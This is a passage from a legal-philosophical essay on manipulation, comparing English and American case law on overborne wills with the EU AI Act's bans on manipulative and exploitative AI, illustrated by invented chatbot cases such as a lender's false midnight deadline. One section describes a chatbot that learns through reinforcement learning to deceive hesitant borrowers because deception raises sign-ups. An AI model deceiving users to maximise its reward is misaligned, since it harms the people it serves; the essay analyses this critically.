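There are good reasons to think so. People usually know more than a company does about what suits them, and a company that manipulates them usually does so for its own ends. If it bypasses their judgement, they are likely to end up with something that suits the company instead. El-Sayed and colleagues give much the same argument as one of their five reasons for studying process harm. They argue that when manipulation limits someone's ability to make an informed choice, it makes that person more likely to choose something bad for them, so dealing with the process addresses a root cause of many bad outcomes.

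Some of their other reasons are practical ones that a welfarist could also accept. It is hard to predict which outcomes will be harmful, since software that encourages people to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Outcomes also have many causes, which makes it difficult to trace them back to a chatbot. A developer who cared about nothing except outcomes might therefore still choose to watch the process. (El-Sayed and colleagues add that there is widespread consensus against the process harms of manipulation. That is probably true in the abstract, but the consensus is thinner when it comes to particular cases. They themselves say that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to hold in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites scientific evidence for exercise while also shaming clients about their bodies.)

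The Commission's weighing of costs and benefits for the smoking chatbot is welfarist in spirit too.

However, a welfarist may not want the law to include a harm condition. Mill based the harm principle on utility, which is puzzling because a state might sometimes maximise happiness by banning things that harm nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Gray suggested that pursuing happiness directly can be self-defeating, so a state may produce more of it by sticking to a fixed rule. The same could be true of manipulation, because companies would be poor and biased judges of which manipulation is good for their customers. A ban with no harm condition might make people better off overall, even though it would also forbid the occasional chatbot that manipulates someone into quitting smoking.

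Edwards defends the law against harmless trespass by comparing a world where the law forbids all trespass with one where it forbids only the harmful kind. In the second world, more people would let themselves into houses, some wrongly believing that the occupants were away. Some owners would spend more on locks, and others who could not afford to would feel less at ease at home. So banning the whole type of act probably prevents harm, even though the nap itself did none. It is easy to make the same argument about AI. If hidden steering were legal whenever it was well meant, anyone who talked to a chatbot would have reason to wonder whether it was steering them.

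Ripstein and Duff both object that this gives the wrong kind of reason. The man in the bed wronged its owner, regardless of how the law affects other burglars and other houses. Likewise, if Tom asked what the chatbot's makers had done wrong, it would be strange to tell him that such practices tend to lower public trust in chatbots, because he wants to know what they did to him.

Edwards argues that someone can consistently hold both that the law should forbid only what is morally wrong and that it should forbid something only if the ban would prevent harm. On this view, Tom has a complaint because the chatbot bypassed his judgement, and the state may act on it because of harm, including harm to other users. Edwards doubts that harmless trespass should be a crime where a ban would prevent no harm, because criminal punishment hurts offenders and their families in ways the state cannot fully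 control. This concern about punishment seems a better argument for a harm condition than the claim that manipulation is bad only when it hurts.

If that claim is right, we no longer need a proxy once we can measure what it stands for. Suppose the chatbot's makers ran good trials and proved that their hidden techniques leave users healthier, richer and no less happy. A welfarist should then drop the objection, and might even want every chatbot to use the techniques. Some welfarists would accept this, but many other people would find such a company more alarming than one whose techniques didn't work very well.

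A welfarist can answer that this alarm is a habit. Manipulation usually does hurt people, so they still object to it when an example is stipulated to be harmless. Raz's account lends this answer some support, since it treats the contempt in manipulation as a matter of convention, and the convention grew out of manipulation's usual effects. Further examples may not settle the matter. But Tom's complaint doesn't seem to rest on a mistaken belief that he is worse off, and he could go on making it while being grateful for his lungs. Unless one is already committed to welfarism, it is more natural to conclude that there are two wrongs, which often occur together.

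### Harm to strangers and losses of two euros

The two wrongs can also happen to different people. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manipulates someone into an act of violence against another person. Article 5(1)(a) covers this, because the significant harm may fall on another person or a group. But the attacker and the victim have separate complaints. The victim's injuries are the same whether the system tricked the attacker or convinced him by open and sincere argument, and an attacker who was tricked has been manipulated even if he injures no one.

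This is a problem for anyone who treats the will test as a branch of the harm test by counting autonomy as an interest. The manipulation set back the attacker's interest, and a court can't use that to assess the victim's broken jaw. A welfarist has less trouble, since welfarists add all the losses together. Under a law that requires both conditions, though, the difference between the two chatbots determines whether the law applies. A chatbot that argued its user into violence without impairing his choice would fall outside Article 5(1)(a), however badly he hurt somebody, and a prosecutor would have to look to other laws, such as those on incitement.

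Small losses spread over many people cause the opposite problem. Suppose a shopping assistant uses hidden cues to sell a more expensive brand of tea, and five million customers each pay €2 a year more as a result. Under a will test, up to five million choices were impaired. The loss under a harm test is either €10 million or practically nothing, depending on whether the law allows individual losses to be added together. The European Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant to whether harm is significant, but also says that individual effects "should be always material and significant in each case". This most likely means that a large number of victims can make an already serious harm worse, but cannot make a €2 loss per person count as serious.

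A welfarist who adds up the customers' losses must also count the company's gain, which is roughly as large. A euro may matter a little more to a customer than to a shareholder, but the net loss could still be tiny. To condemn the scheme, a welfarist would have to look for indirect harms, such as tea companies competing over who has the best tricks rather than over tea. Feinberg's definition gives a more direct answer, because each customer has suffered a small wrongful setback that the company's profit does not cancel.

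But if a €2 setback counts as harm, a harm principle protects little liberty. Gray eventually came to this view of Mill's version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his argument that once conduct does any harm to others, however trivial, the principle no longer rules out substantial restrictions. Requiring the harm to be significant avoids this problem, but it also lets the tea company keep its €10 million unless some other law applies.

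## What happened when courts asked whether a will had been overborne?

Even when losses are large, a regulator applying Article 5(1)(a) must also show that a technique impaired somebody's decision. English and American judges have long faced a similar question in cases about last wills, confessions to the police and contracts. They have often had to decide whether pressure had "overborne" a person's will, so that what the person signed or said was no longer really their own decision.

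In contract cases about duress, courts have broadly moved from examining the victim's state of mind to examining the conduct of whoever applied the pressure. Lawyers often describe the whole history of the overborne will this way, but the description is about half true of confessions and fits last wills and marriages badly.

### Led but not driven

A last will, or testament, is valid only if the person making it acts freely. In 1868 an English jury had to decide whether a husband had made his freely. According to *Undue Influence*, the Pall Mall Gazette's report of the trial, he was undoubtedly sane. The only issue was whether his wife had exercised *undue influence*, the legal term for influence that invalidates a testament, gift or contract.

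In *Hall v Hall*, the judge, Sir James Wilde, told the jury that some influence is lawful. A wife may argue with her husband and appeal to his affection, gratitude or pity. But pressure of any kind invalidates a will if it overpowers the testator's volition "without convincing the judgement". Wilde included nagging that a man gives in to for peace and quiet, even if nobody uses or threatens force. He said a testator "may be led but not driven". The jury found against the will. Wilde's test might fairly easily settle the case of a parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging, which is hard to decide by asking whether the choice was informed.

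Coercion is hard to prove in a dispute over a will. The same words might persuade one person and wear down another, and by the time of the trial the person who made the will is dead and cannot say which happened. The people who knew them best may also stand to inherit. The challenger still has to prove coercion, and the claims that reach court often fail, according to Today's Wills and Probate's *Coercive control*.

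English judges have kept the test all the same, and were still citing Wilde's words in 2010. One reason is probably that people are entitled to leave their money to whoever has been kind or persuasive, and a looser rule would let disappointed relatives overturn honest testaments. (The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, does want courts to be able to infer undue influence from reasonable grounds for suspicion, as the Law Gazette reported.)

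### Confessions and the voice of God

American courts exclude involuntary confessions. The classic statement of the test for voluntariness is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Culombe v. Connecticut* (1961). Arthur Culombe was thirty-three, intellectually disabled and unable to read. Police investigating a double murder picked him up on a Saturday and questioned him on and off until he confessed on the Wednesday. When he asked for a lawyer, the lieutenant in charge said he could have any lawyer he named, knowing that Culombe could not use a telephone directory. The lieutenant also got Culombe's wife to urge him to tell the truth, and called his thirteen-year-old daughter into the room.

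In Culombe v. Connecticut, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote, in an opinion that only one colleague joined, that a confession is inadmissible if the suspect's will has been "overborne and his capacity for self-determination critically impaired". To apply this test, a court establishes what happened in the police station, infers how the suspect reacted, and decides whether that reaction was legally involuntary. Frankfurter admitted that the last two steps are hard to separate in practice. He called voluntariness "an amphibian" because it is both a description of a state of mind and a legal judgement about it. No one can observe that state of mind directly, so the evidence was circumstantial: the length of the detention, the tactics, Culombe's disability and his distress after seeing his family. The Court threw out the confession.

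The test could also cover hidden influence. *Constitutional Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, describes a murder suspect with a sinus condition. Police introduced him to a psychiatrist skilled in hypnosis, whom they passed off as a general practitioner. The psychiatrist drew out a confession with a subtle mixture of threats and promises of leniency. A court held that this was coercion, though the suspect can't have known how he was being influenced.

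In all these cases the police had done something wrong and the suspect's will had been impaired, so the courts did not have to decide which of the two mattered. The question arose in 1983, when Francis Connelly walked up to a policeman in Denver and said that he had murdered someone. He had flown in from Boston because, as he later told a psychiatrist, the voice of God had ordered him to confess or kill himself. The psychiatrist testified that Connelly understood his rights, but that his illness interfered with his ability to make free and rational choices. The Colorado courts excluded the confession, although the police had done nothing wrong.

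The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Colorado v. Connelly* (1986). It held that a confession is involuntary under the Constitution's due process clause only if coercive police conduct helped to produce it. Without this limit, Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote, courts would have to "divine a defendant's motivation" even where the government had not pressured him. Courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and the police had not committed any in this case. Rehnquist added that notions of free will had no place in deciding whether Connelly had waived his right to silence.

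Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the earlier cases had treated free will as a concern in its own right. All of them involved police misconduct, but he took that to show only that the Court had never had to decide a case like Connelly's. Justice John Paul Stevens took a position between the majority and Brennan. He thought Connelly's first statements were involuntary, like Lady Macbeth's sleepwalking speech, but that the state could use them because it had not compelled them.

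Brennan seems right about the older opinions, which often refer to free choice, but the majority has the better argument about what a rule against coercion can achieve. *Connelly* narrowed the test without abolishing it. A suspect's mental condition still matters as evidence of how easily the police could coerce him, and police misconduct alone does not make a confession involuntary. Article 5(1)(a) works similarly. If a man believes that an ordinary chatbot is God and gives away his savings, his judgement is badly impaired, but the ban does not apply unless the system used one of the forbidden techniques.

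The burden of proof differs in the suspect's favour. Prosecutors who want to use a disputed confession have to prove that it was voluntary, though only on the balance of probabilities.

### Atiyah: people under duress do choose

The doctrine of *duress* covers contracts that someone agrees to under threat. English law once confined it largely to violence. In the 1970s judges accepted that a threat to someone's business could also be duress. To distinguish duress from hard bargaining, they said commercial pressure counted only if it amounted to "coercion of the will", so that the victim had not truly consented.

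In a 1982 article, *Economic Duress and the "Overborne Will"*, the Oxford law professor Patrick Atiyah attacked the idea that duress overcomes a person's will. He argued that a person who signs a contract at gunpoint knows what it is, compares signing with being shot, and chooses to sign. If anything, the threat makes them more determined to sign. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had already accepted in criminal law that people under duress still choose what they do. In 1975 it considered the case of a man who said the IRA had forced him to drive its gunmen to a killing, and it treated duress as a possible excuse for something he had done intentionally. If even a person held at gunpoint still chooses, judges cannot use an overborne will to tell a gunman from a tough negotiator. Atiyah concluded that they should ask which kinds of pressure are permissible. Sarah Buss later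 made much the same point about manipulators.

Most of Atiyah's argument holds even if judges never took the phrase literally, and meant only that the victim faced a choice nobody should have to face. A judge has to look at the threat to know which choices those are.

Lord Scarman partly moved away from the idea of an overborne will at about the same time, in *Universe Tankships Inc of Monrovia v International Transport Workers Federation*. He still required "compulsion of the will", along with illegitimate pressure, but explained that the typical victim submits intentionally after realising that there is no other practical choice. More recent accounts drop the overborne will altogether. *Chapter 8 in essence*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, bases duress on the blameworthy conduct of the person making the threat. The claimant must show that illegitimate pressure led them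 to agree and, in cases of economic pressure, that they had no practicable alternative. Courts can investigate this without a theory of the will by finding out what the threat was, whether another supplier was available and whether there was time to go to court.

When courts focus on the defendant's conduct, people who had very little choice can be left without a remedy. In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), a small travel agent sold almost nothing but tickets to and from Pakistan. The airline cut the agent's ticket supply, then offered a new contract on condition that the agent gave up its claims to unpaid commission. The agent could hardly refuse, but it still lost because the airline had threatened only what it was legally entitled to do, and the court did not find the airline's conduct bad enough to make the pressure illegitimate.

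### Trust and a transaction that calls for explanation

Undue influence also applies to gifts and contracts between living people. In those cases, English judges still asked whether the person's will had been overcome, but they made the test easier to satisfy. The main authority is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (No 2)* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals about wives who had mortgaged their share of the family home to secure their husbands' business debts.

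Lord Nicholls defined influence as undue if the consent it produces cannot fairly count as "the expression of a person's free will". The claimant does not have to prove any disadvantage, so there is no harm test, though he thought disputes would rarely arise over harmless transactions.

A claimant who alleges undue influence must prove it, but seldom has a witness to what the couple said in private. Lord Nicholls explained that the claimant can normally rely on two other facts instead: that they trusted the other party to look after their financial affairs, and that the transaction calls for explanation because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it. Once the claimant has proved both, the *evidential burden* shifts to the other party, who must produce evidence that the transaction had an innocent explanation. Otherwise, the court may infer undue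 influence.

In an 1881 case that Lord Nicholls used as an illustration, an impoverished father persuaded his children to mortgage their inheritance to pay his debts. No direct evidence showed that he had put pressure on them, but the children won. They were still under his control and knew nothing of business, and he did not come to court to explain himself.

Trust alone does not shift the burden of proof to the stronger party. If it did, a parent might have to justify every Christmas present from a child. For some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law presumes that one person had influence over the other, and the stronger party cannot dispute this. Even then, the burden shifts only if the transaction calls for explanation. The law does not presume influence between husband and wife, because it is not unusual for a wife to give her husband a large benefit.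 A wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not ordinarily call for explanation either, because the family may live off the business.

Lord Nicholls also said that the greater the disadvantage to a vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation must be. Loss is therefore evidence of the wrong, though not an element of it.

A solicitor's advice does not prove that a decision was free, because a person can understand a gift completely and still make it under someone's influence. Even so, the Lords did not require banks to find out whether a husband had put pressure on his wife. Lord Nicholls thought that this inquiry would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive. Banks need only take reasonable steps to make sure that she understands what she is signing, which is much easier to check than whether she is acting freely. They usually do this by relying on a solicitor's confirmation.

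### Where judges still look at the victim

| | What the court decides about the person | What it decides about the other side | How the test changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last wills (England) | Pressure overpowered their volition | Somebody applied the pressure | Hardly at all |
| Confessions (US) | Their will was overborne | Police used coercion | Conduct became an explicit requirement in 1986 |
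| Duress in contract (England) | The pressure led them to agree | The pressure was illegitimate | Conduct largely replaced the overborne will |
| Undue influence in gifts and contracts (England) | Their consent was not free | Somebody misused influence | Kept, with help from inference |
| Marriage under duress (UK) | They did not really consent | No separate test of blame | Kept |

In the Australian case of *Thorne v Kennedy*, Ms Thorne had moved to Australia to marry a wealthy man, who made it clear shortly before the wedding that it would not happen unless she signed a prenuptial agreement. She signed against her own solicitor's advice. The High Court of Australia (2017) set aside that agreement and a later one, partly for undue influence, where her lack of free choice was central. But Australian Contract Law quotes the judges as writing that duress "does not require that the person's will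 be overborne". According to Mondaq's *Thorne v Kennedy*, the trial judge had relied on her financial inequality, her lack of permanent status in the country, her dependence on her fiancé and her hopes of becoming a mother. Most of these are facts about her situation rather than his conduct.

Marriage cases are clearer still. In 2006 an English court annulled the marriage of a woman whose parents had lured her to Pakistan and threatened to kill themselves if she refused the groom. The court found that duress had overborne her will, according to the barristers' chambers 4PB. In a 2008 case in Northern Ireland, a woman had married because her boyfriend would otherwise have had to go home to Cape Town. The judge asked whether the pressure had destroyed the reality of her consent and found that it had not, because the choice "was for her to make" (judgment on the legal database BAILII and the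 Judiciary NI website).

The purpose of each case may explain the pattern better than a general trend. A court deciding whether a testament or a marriage is really a person's own act can hardly avoid examining that person's state of mind, and in a marriage case the bridegroom may have done nothing wrong. When the decision is meant to discourage misconduct, as with confessions to police, the court has more reason to start with what the other side did.

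### What a regulator would have to prove

Fines under the AI Act are meant to discourage misconduct, so it makes sense for a regulator to start with the technique. But proving that the technique was bad does not prove that it impaired anyone's decision.

The regulator does not have to show that anyone's will was overborne. "Appreciably" impaired is a lower threshold than Frankfurter's "critically", and Atiyah's and Buss's criticisms do little to weaken the case for it. Causation may be harder to prove, because Article 5(1)(a) requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken, whereas in contract law a threat of violence need only be *a* reason for signing.

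A regulator cannot observe an impaired decision directly, just as Frankfurter could not, and will have to infer one from what the system did, what state the user was in and what the user did next. It may have better evidence than the probate courts had, because a chatbot's messages can be logged, while nobody recorded what Mrs Hall said to her husband. But the regulator will not be able to tell from the logs why the user gave in. A clear disclosure should not settle the question either, just as a solicitor's advice does not.

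The reasoning in *Etridge* might help a regulator prove manipulation. Suppose a man has confided in an AI companion for two years, and one week its replies turn cold and he spends €6,000 on virtual gifts for it. He trusted it, and the spending calls for explanation. The Act doesn't presume manipulation from such facts, but Lord Nicholls described the shift of burden as an ordinary way of drawing inferences from facts, so a regulator could try the same argument. A court might still want firmer proof before imposing a heavy fine than before releasing a wife from a mortgage.

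The argument would not help Ana, whose companion talked her out of cancelling, because renewing a cheap subscription is as ordinary as giving a Christmas present and needs no more explanation. An impaired decision will probably be easiest to prove when the loss is large, so the will test and the harm test in Article 5(1)(a) may often depend on the same evidence.

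## How does the EU's ban on manipulative AI combine the two tests?

The same evidence may support both tests, but Article 5(1)(a) still treats them as separate conditions, and a regulator who fails on either one loses the case. The fullest official explanation is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). On the Commission's reading, the ban applies only if all of the following are true:

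- Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
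- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm. The conditions about techniques and decisions make up the will test, and the condition about significant harm is the harm test.

In an invented case, Marek is thinking of borrowing €3,000 from an online lender at a very high interest rate. He asks about the repayments twice and then stops typing, and the lender's chatbot detects that he is hesitating. It tells him that the offer ends at midnight. This is false, and he could get the same loan tomorrow or next month. Marek signs ten minutes before midnight. He can't afford the repayments, falls behind with his rent, and loses his flat within a year.

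The European Commission gives mixed advice on how strictly to read the conditions. It wants regulators to interpret the bans in Article 5 narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines. But for harm, it recommends a "comprehensive approach" that includes indirect effects, because the Act aims at a high level of protection. Marek's case is clear enough that this matters little, but it could matter in closer cases. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding answer.

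### What kind of technique a false deadline is

A false deadline is most clearly a deceptive technique, which the European Commission understands as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing them in ways that undermine their free choice. The lender could not defend itself by pointing out that the chatbot had introduced itself as an AI. The Commission thinks such labels reduce the risk of deception but accepts that they may not always be enough, and in any case Marek's mistake was about the deadline, which the label did not address.

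The deadline is probably also a purposefully manipulative technique. The European Commission takes this to mean a technique that is designed, or objectively aims, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy, typically by exploiting a bias, a psychological weakness or the person's situation. The chatbot produced the deadline just when Marek was wavering. In a similar example in the Guidelines, an advertising system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy.

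One could even argue that the technique was subliminal. The usual examples are stimuli too brief or faint to notice, but the European Commission also describes subliminal techniques as ones that leave a person unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects on their decisions. Marek read the message about the deadline, but he did not know that his own hesitation had triggered it. Taken literally, this description would cover much ordinary advertising, since few people know how an advertisement influences them. A regulator who has a false statement in the chat log doesn't need to rely on such a broad reading.

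These definitions make the conditions overlap more than the list suggests. If a technique is manipulative only when it undermines free choice, a regulator who proves that a technique is manipulative has also proved much of what is needed to show an impaired decision. Harm is part of the definition too. The European Commission gives two examples of manipulative techniques, background sounds or images that alter people's mood and messages tailored to their weaknesses, and describes the influence in both as strong enough to create significant harm. Deception is easier to separate from the other conditions, because a regulator can check whether an offer really ended at midnight without knowing anything about Marek.

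### If nobody told the chatbot to lie

Suppose nobody at the lender wrote the message about midnight. The company trained its chatbot by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a system for getting a chosen result, in this case a signed loan. The chatbot learned to use deadlines on people who hesitate, because deadlines made them more likely to sign.

The European Commission says the ban in Article 5(1)(a) can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully" in the text, because the article is about what an AI system does. A system may pick up manipulative techniques from training data that is full of them, or because they earn good ratings from the people who score its answers. It may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. The Commission also drops the word "purposefully" when it discusses deceptive techniques, although in the article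 the word could apply to those as well.

It makes sense not to require human intention, because the ban would otherwise miss systems that discover tricks by themselves. The article also covers techniques that merely have the *effect* of distorting behaviour. But "purposefully" must still mean something, and a company facing a large fine will probably argue that only a person can have a purpose.

The European Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It also says that *hallucination* may not count as deception. Hallucination is when an AI system produces false information that its developers never intended, and it is particularly likely to be excused if the provider has warned users about it, built in safeguards and kept the system out of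 sensitive areas such as health and elections.

So the ban might not apply to a chatbot that made up a midnight deadline once, as it might make up a shop's opening hours. The lender's logs could help distinguish an error from a technique. If the chatbot invents a deadline for one customer in five hundred, regardless of whether they hesitate, that looks like an error. If it invents one for a third of the customers who hesitate and for almost nobody else, it has probably learned a technique.

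The lender couldn't excuse the deadline as an experiment either. The Act exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, so developers may study manipulative techniques in the laboratory. But the European Commission points out that this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, which have separate rules requiring participants' informed consent.

### Was Marek's decision impaired?

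The European Commission takes "appreciable" impairment to mean a substantially reduced ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. That is arguably stricter than the article, since "appreciable" can mean only large enough to notice. The Commission also sets a high standard for an informed decision, which requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Marek knew the interest rate, but he didn't know that the chatbot was reacting to his hesitation or that he could wait until the next day to decide, which was the option he most needed.

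Regulators ask whether the technique is likely to impair the decision of an average person in the group the system targets, so they do not normally have to decide how suggestible Marek is. The European Commission borrows this *average-person standard* from consumer law. Here the group might be the people who apply to this lender for a loan. A typical applicant would very likely hurry if they believed the offer was about to end.

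But when the average individual is a poor guide, as with highly personalised manipulation, the European Commission lets the regulator consider specific people instead. Suppose the chatbot had learned from earlier conversations that Marek gives in when someone mentions his father's bankruptcy. The average applicant's father has not gone bankrupt, so asking how they would react would be pointless. This exception partly answers Cohen's complaint that the law should treat anyone as potentially vulnerable. Chatbots routinely adapt to each user, so the exception may cover more cases than the average-individual test.

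Marek may have needed the money so urgently that he would have signed without any deadline. The article's wording suggests that the case would then fail, but the European Commission does not require the effects on behaviour to have fully materialised. It is enough to show that they are likely or that the technique can produce them. A regulator can show this using scientific knowledge and information about how the system affects people in real life.

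On this reading, a comparison between groups of customers could be enough. For example, 40% of hesitant applicants might sign when the chatbot mentions a deadline and 25% when it doesn't. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the deadline changes the decision of about fifteen people in every hundred, even though nobody can tell whether Marek is one of them. This effect is much easier to prove than Marek's state of mind. This reading also fits the purpose of the ban, which is to keep harmful systems off the market, not to decide whether Marek's contract is valid.

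A lender that uses false deadlines to change people's decisions can meet the condition through that objective alone, even if the technique hasn't worked on anybody yet. According to the European Commission, the objective may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, and companies seldom mention it in the instructions for use. The regulator would still have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely.

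### When is harm significant?

The Act doesn't define significant harm, and the European Commission does not set a minimum sum. It asks regulators to judge each case by several factors:

| Factor | What the regulator considers | Marek's €3,000 loan |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the harm is, including how different kinds of harm combine | He loses his home, which may also affect his health |
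| Context and cumulative effects | The person's existing situation, and effects that add up | He had little money to begin with |
| Scale and intensity | How far the harm extends, and how many people it affects | Other hesitant applicants may suffer too |
| Vulnerability | Whether those affected are more easily harmed, as children or disabled people may be | Depends on his circumstances |
| Duration and reversibility | Whether the harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it | Finding another flat may take him years |

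Marek's loss is clearly significant. Because the ban also covers harm that is reasonably likely, a regulator who examined the chatbot in time could have acted before he was evicted.

To decide whether harm was reasonably likely, the European Commission looks particularly at whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable measures to prevent it. Harm doesn't count if it comes from outside factors that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of something in their private life that the company doesn't know about.

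Suppose Marek lost his job a month after he signed. The lender might say that unemployment, not the deadline, ruined him. But part of a lender's job is to estimate whether people will be able to repay, and some of its borrowers lose their jobs every year. The lender would have a better argument if Marek could easily afford the loan and then lost his flat in a fire.

The European Commission recommends safeguards including clear information about what the system can do, user controls, compliance with other laws and good industry practice. Responsibility depends on who was able to act. If a software firm sold the chatbot with a filter against false claims and the lender switched the filter off, the lender is mainly to blame. If there was never a filter, the software firm may have broken the ban too.

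Article 5(1)(a) does not mention a defence for companies that took care, but the Guidelines come close to creating one. In one example, a well-being chatbot pushes certain users to exercise without rest or water until they suffer something like a heart attack. The European Commission says the ban applies because the chatbot can distort users' behaviour in a seriously harmful way *and* the provider has not taken appropriate measures against this. This resembles negligence law, and American courts made a comparable move when they began to require police misconduct before excluding a confession. The justification is similar, since fining a company that did everything it reasonably could would do little to deter anyone.

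Under this approach, though, two borrowers could sign the same loan because of the same lie and lose the same amount, and the ban might protect only the one whose lender had tested its chatbot badly. A court that started from the wording of the article might not accept this.

### An honest pitch for the same loan

Suppose instead that the lender really does end its offer at midnight, for everyone. The chatbot tells Marek this, states the total cost of the loan, and reminds him how pleasant it would be to have a car that starts in winter. He signs and loses his flat as before. The harm is the same, but Article 5(1)(a) almost certainly does not apply, because the chatbot used lawful persuasion.

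The European Commission describes persuasion as using arguments or information to appeal to reason and emotions, while informing people accurately, explaining the system's aims and leaving them able to judge for themselves. An appeal to emotion is therefore not manipulation by itself, and neither is personalised advertising. Consent also matters, because people who know about an attempt to influence them can choose whether to accept it. A company that obeys other transparency and fairness laws, such as data protection law, is less likely to be breaking the ban on manipulative AI.

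It also matters what a system does with the weakness it detects. The European Commission accepts that AI systems for loans and mortgages may consider a customer's age or financial situation if they comply with the relevant laws and are designed to protect and support vulnerable customers. If the chatbot had noticed Marek's hesitation and offered him a week to think or a talk with a debt adviser, few people would object to it reading his mood.

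A harder case falls between the honest pitch and the lie. Suppose the lender does withdraw its offer at midnight, but only from customers who hesitate. Everything the chatbot tells Marek is true, but it leaves out the important fact that he faces a deadline only because he was having doubts. A regulator could reasonably call this purposefully manipulative, since it puts pressure on people because they are thinking. The lender would reply that shops are free to end their offers whenever they like.

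The European Commission also distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by whose interests are served, which is less helpful. It says manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the expense of the other person's autonomy and well-being, while persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. That may be true of typical cases, but it would be a poor test. Someone who openly asks a colleague to donate a kidney is persuading her to do something that is bad for her health, and the chatbot that secretly gets smokers to quit is manipulating them for their own good. The distinction would also make manipulation depend on harm, so the two tests would no longer be separate.

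### The same lie for €15

A second lender offers only small advances of €200 until payday, for a fee of €15. When Marek hesitates, its chatbot invents the same midnight deadline. He takes the money, repays it on time and is €15 worse off.

| Condition | €3,000 loan | €15 fee |
|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market or in use | Yes | Yes |
| Listed technique | Yes, a false deadline | Yes, the same one |
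| Appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | Yes, he didn't know he could wait | Yes, for the same reason |
| A decision he would not otherwise have taken | Probably, if the evidence shows that deadlines change decisions | Probably, on the same evidence |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Yes | No |
| Causal link to that harm | Yes | There is no significant harm to link to |
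| Does Article 5(1)(a) apply? | Yes | No |

The chatbot lied to Marek in the same way and for the same reason. Only the harm and the causal link that depends on it have changed. The AI Act's ban does not protect him here, though other EU laws may.

The result is less certain when more than a single fee is considered. The ban applies to an AI system, and the harm may fall on another person, so a lender that used one chatbot to sell both products could not defend itself by pointing to the customers who lost €15. Their conversations would be evidence against a system that was ruining other people. Repetition also matters, because the European Commission thinks short-lived effects may count for more if they occur frequently. If Marek paid the fee every week for a year, he would lose €780, which might well be significant for someone already choosing between food and heating.

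Adding up different people's losses is more doubtful, as it was for the shoppers who each overpaid €2 for tea, because the Commission wants the effect on each individual to be significant. Denmark's agency for digital government, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, takes a looser view in *Forbudt brug af AI* ("Prohibited use of AI"), its short guide to Article 5(1)(b). It says the harm must be serious, either for the individual or because it affects many people. The Commission gives "significant harm" the same meaning in Article 5(1)(a) and Article 5(1)(b), so if the Danish agency means its wording literally, it could act against a lender that a regulator following the Commission would have to leave alone.

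### Why Article 5(1)(b) does not ask about informed decisions

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The exploitation must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting their behaviour, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The regulator doesn't need to prove a listed technique or an appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision. (In an online summary, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur lists the techniques as a condition of both bans, but the wording of Article 5(1)(b) does not include them.)

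The European Commission explains that these vulnerabilities already reduce people's capacity to make informed decisions, so they cannot protect themselves as other adults might. In effect, the law presumes an impairment that a regulator would have to prove under Article 5(1)(a). English judges do something similar when they presume that a solicitor has influence over a client. A minimal will test remains, because the system must still have the aim or effect of distorting the person's behaviour.

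This explanation fits a six-year-old better than a man in debt. Someone who has managed four loans at once may understand interest rates better than most people do. His difficulty is that he has no good alternatives, which is closer to economic duress. There are good reasons to stop companies from exploiting his lack of alternatives, but they don't really depend on his having a weak capacity for informed decisions.

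If Marek was already over-indebted or had recently lost his job, Article 5(1)(b) might apply to the €3,000 loan, since the European Commission thinks that even temporary circumstances of this kind can count. The lender could then be breaking the law even if the deadline was genuine. In one of the Commission's examples, an algorithm targets people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation and shows them advertisements for predatory financial products. The example doesn't require the advertisements to be false.

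Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone may experience it and it is not specifically social or economic in the Commission's sense. A company whose AI companion exploits lonely adults therefore risks breaching Article 5(1)(a) instead, where the regulator must prove that the person's decision was impaired. A lonely child or an isolated pensioner may still qualify under Article 5(1)(b) because of their age. When both bans seem to fit, the European Commission would apply the one that matches the dominant aspect of the exploitation. Article 5(1)(a) covers a false deadline that works on everyone, and Article 5(1)(b) a chatbot that seeks out debtors.

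Keeping the harm test in Article 5(1)(b) makes sense, because otherwise the ban would cover a lot of helpful software. For example, an app might use a small child's love of stickers to get her to brush her teeth. The app exploits a weakness that comes with her age and changes what she does, but it is lawful because she comes to no harm. The harm test matters less under Article 5(1)(a), where the need for a listed technique already excludes many innocent systems. The European Commission applies the test more cautiously to vulnerable people, since a risk that is acceptable for most adults may be unacceptable for a child.

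### Fines, regulators and cases so far

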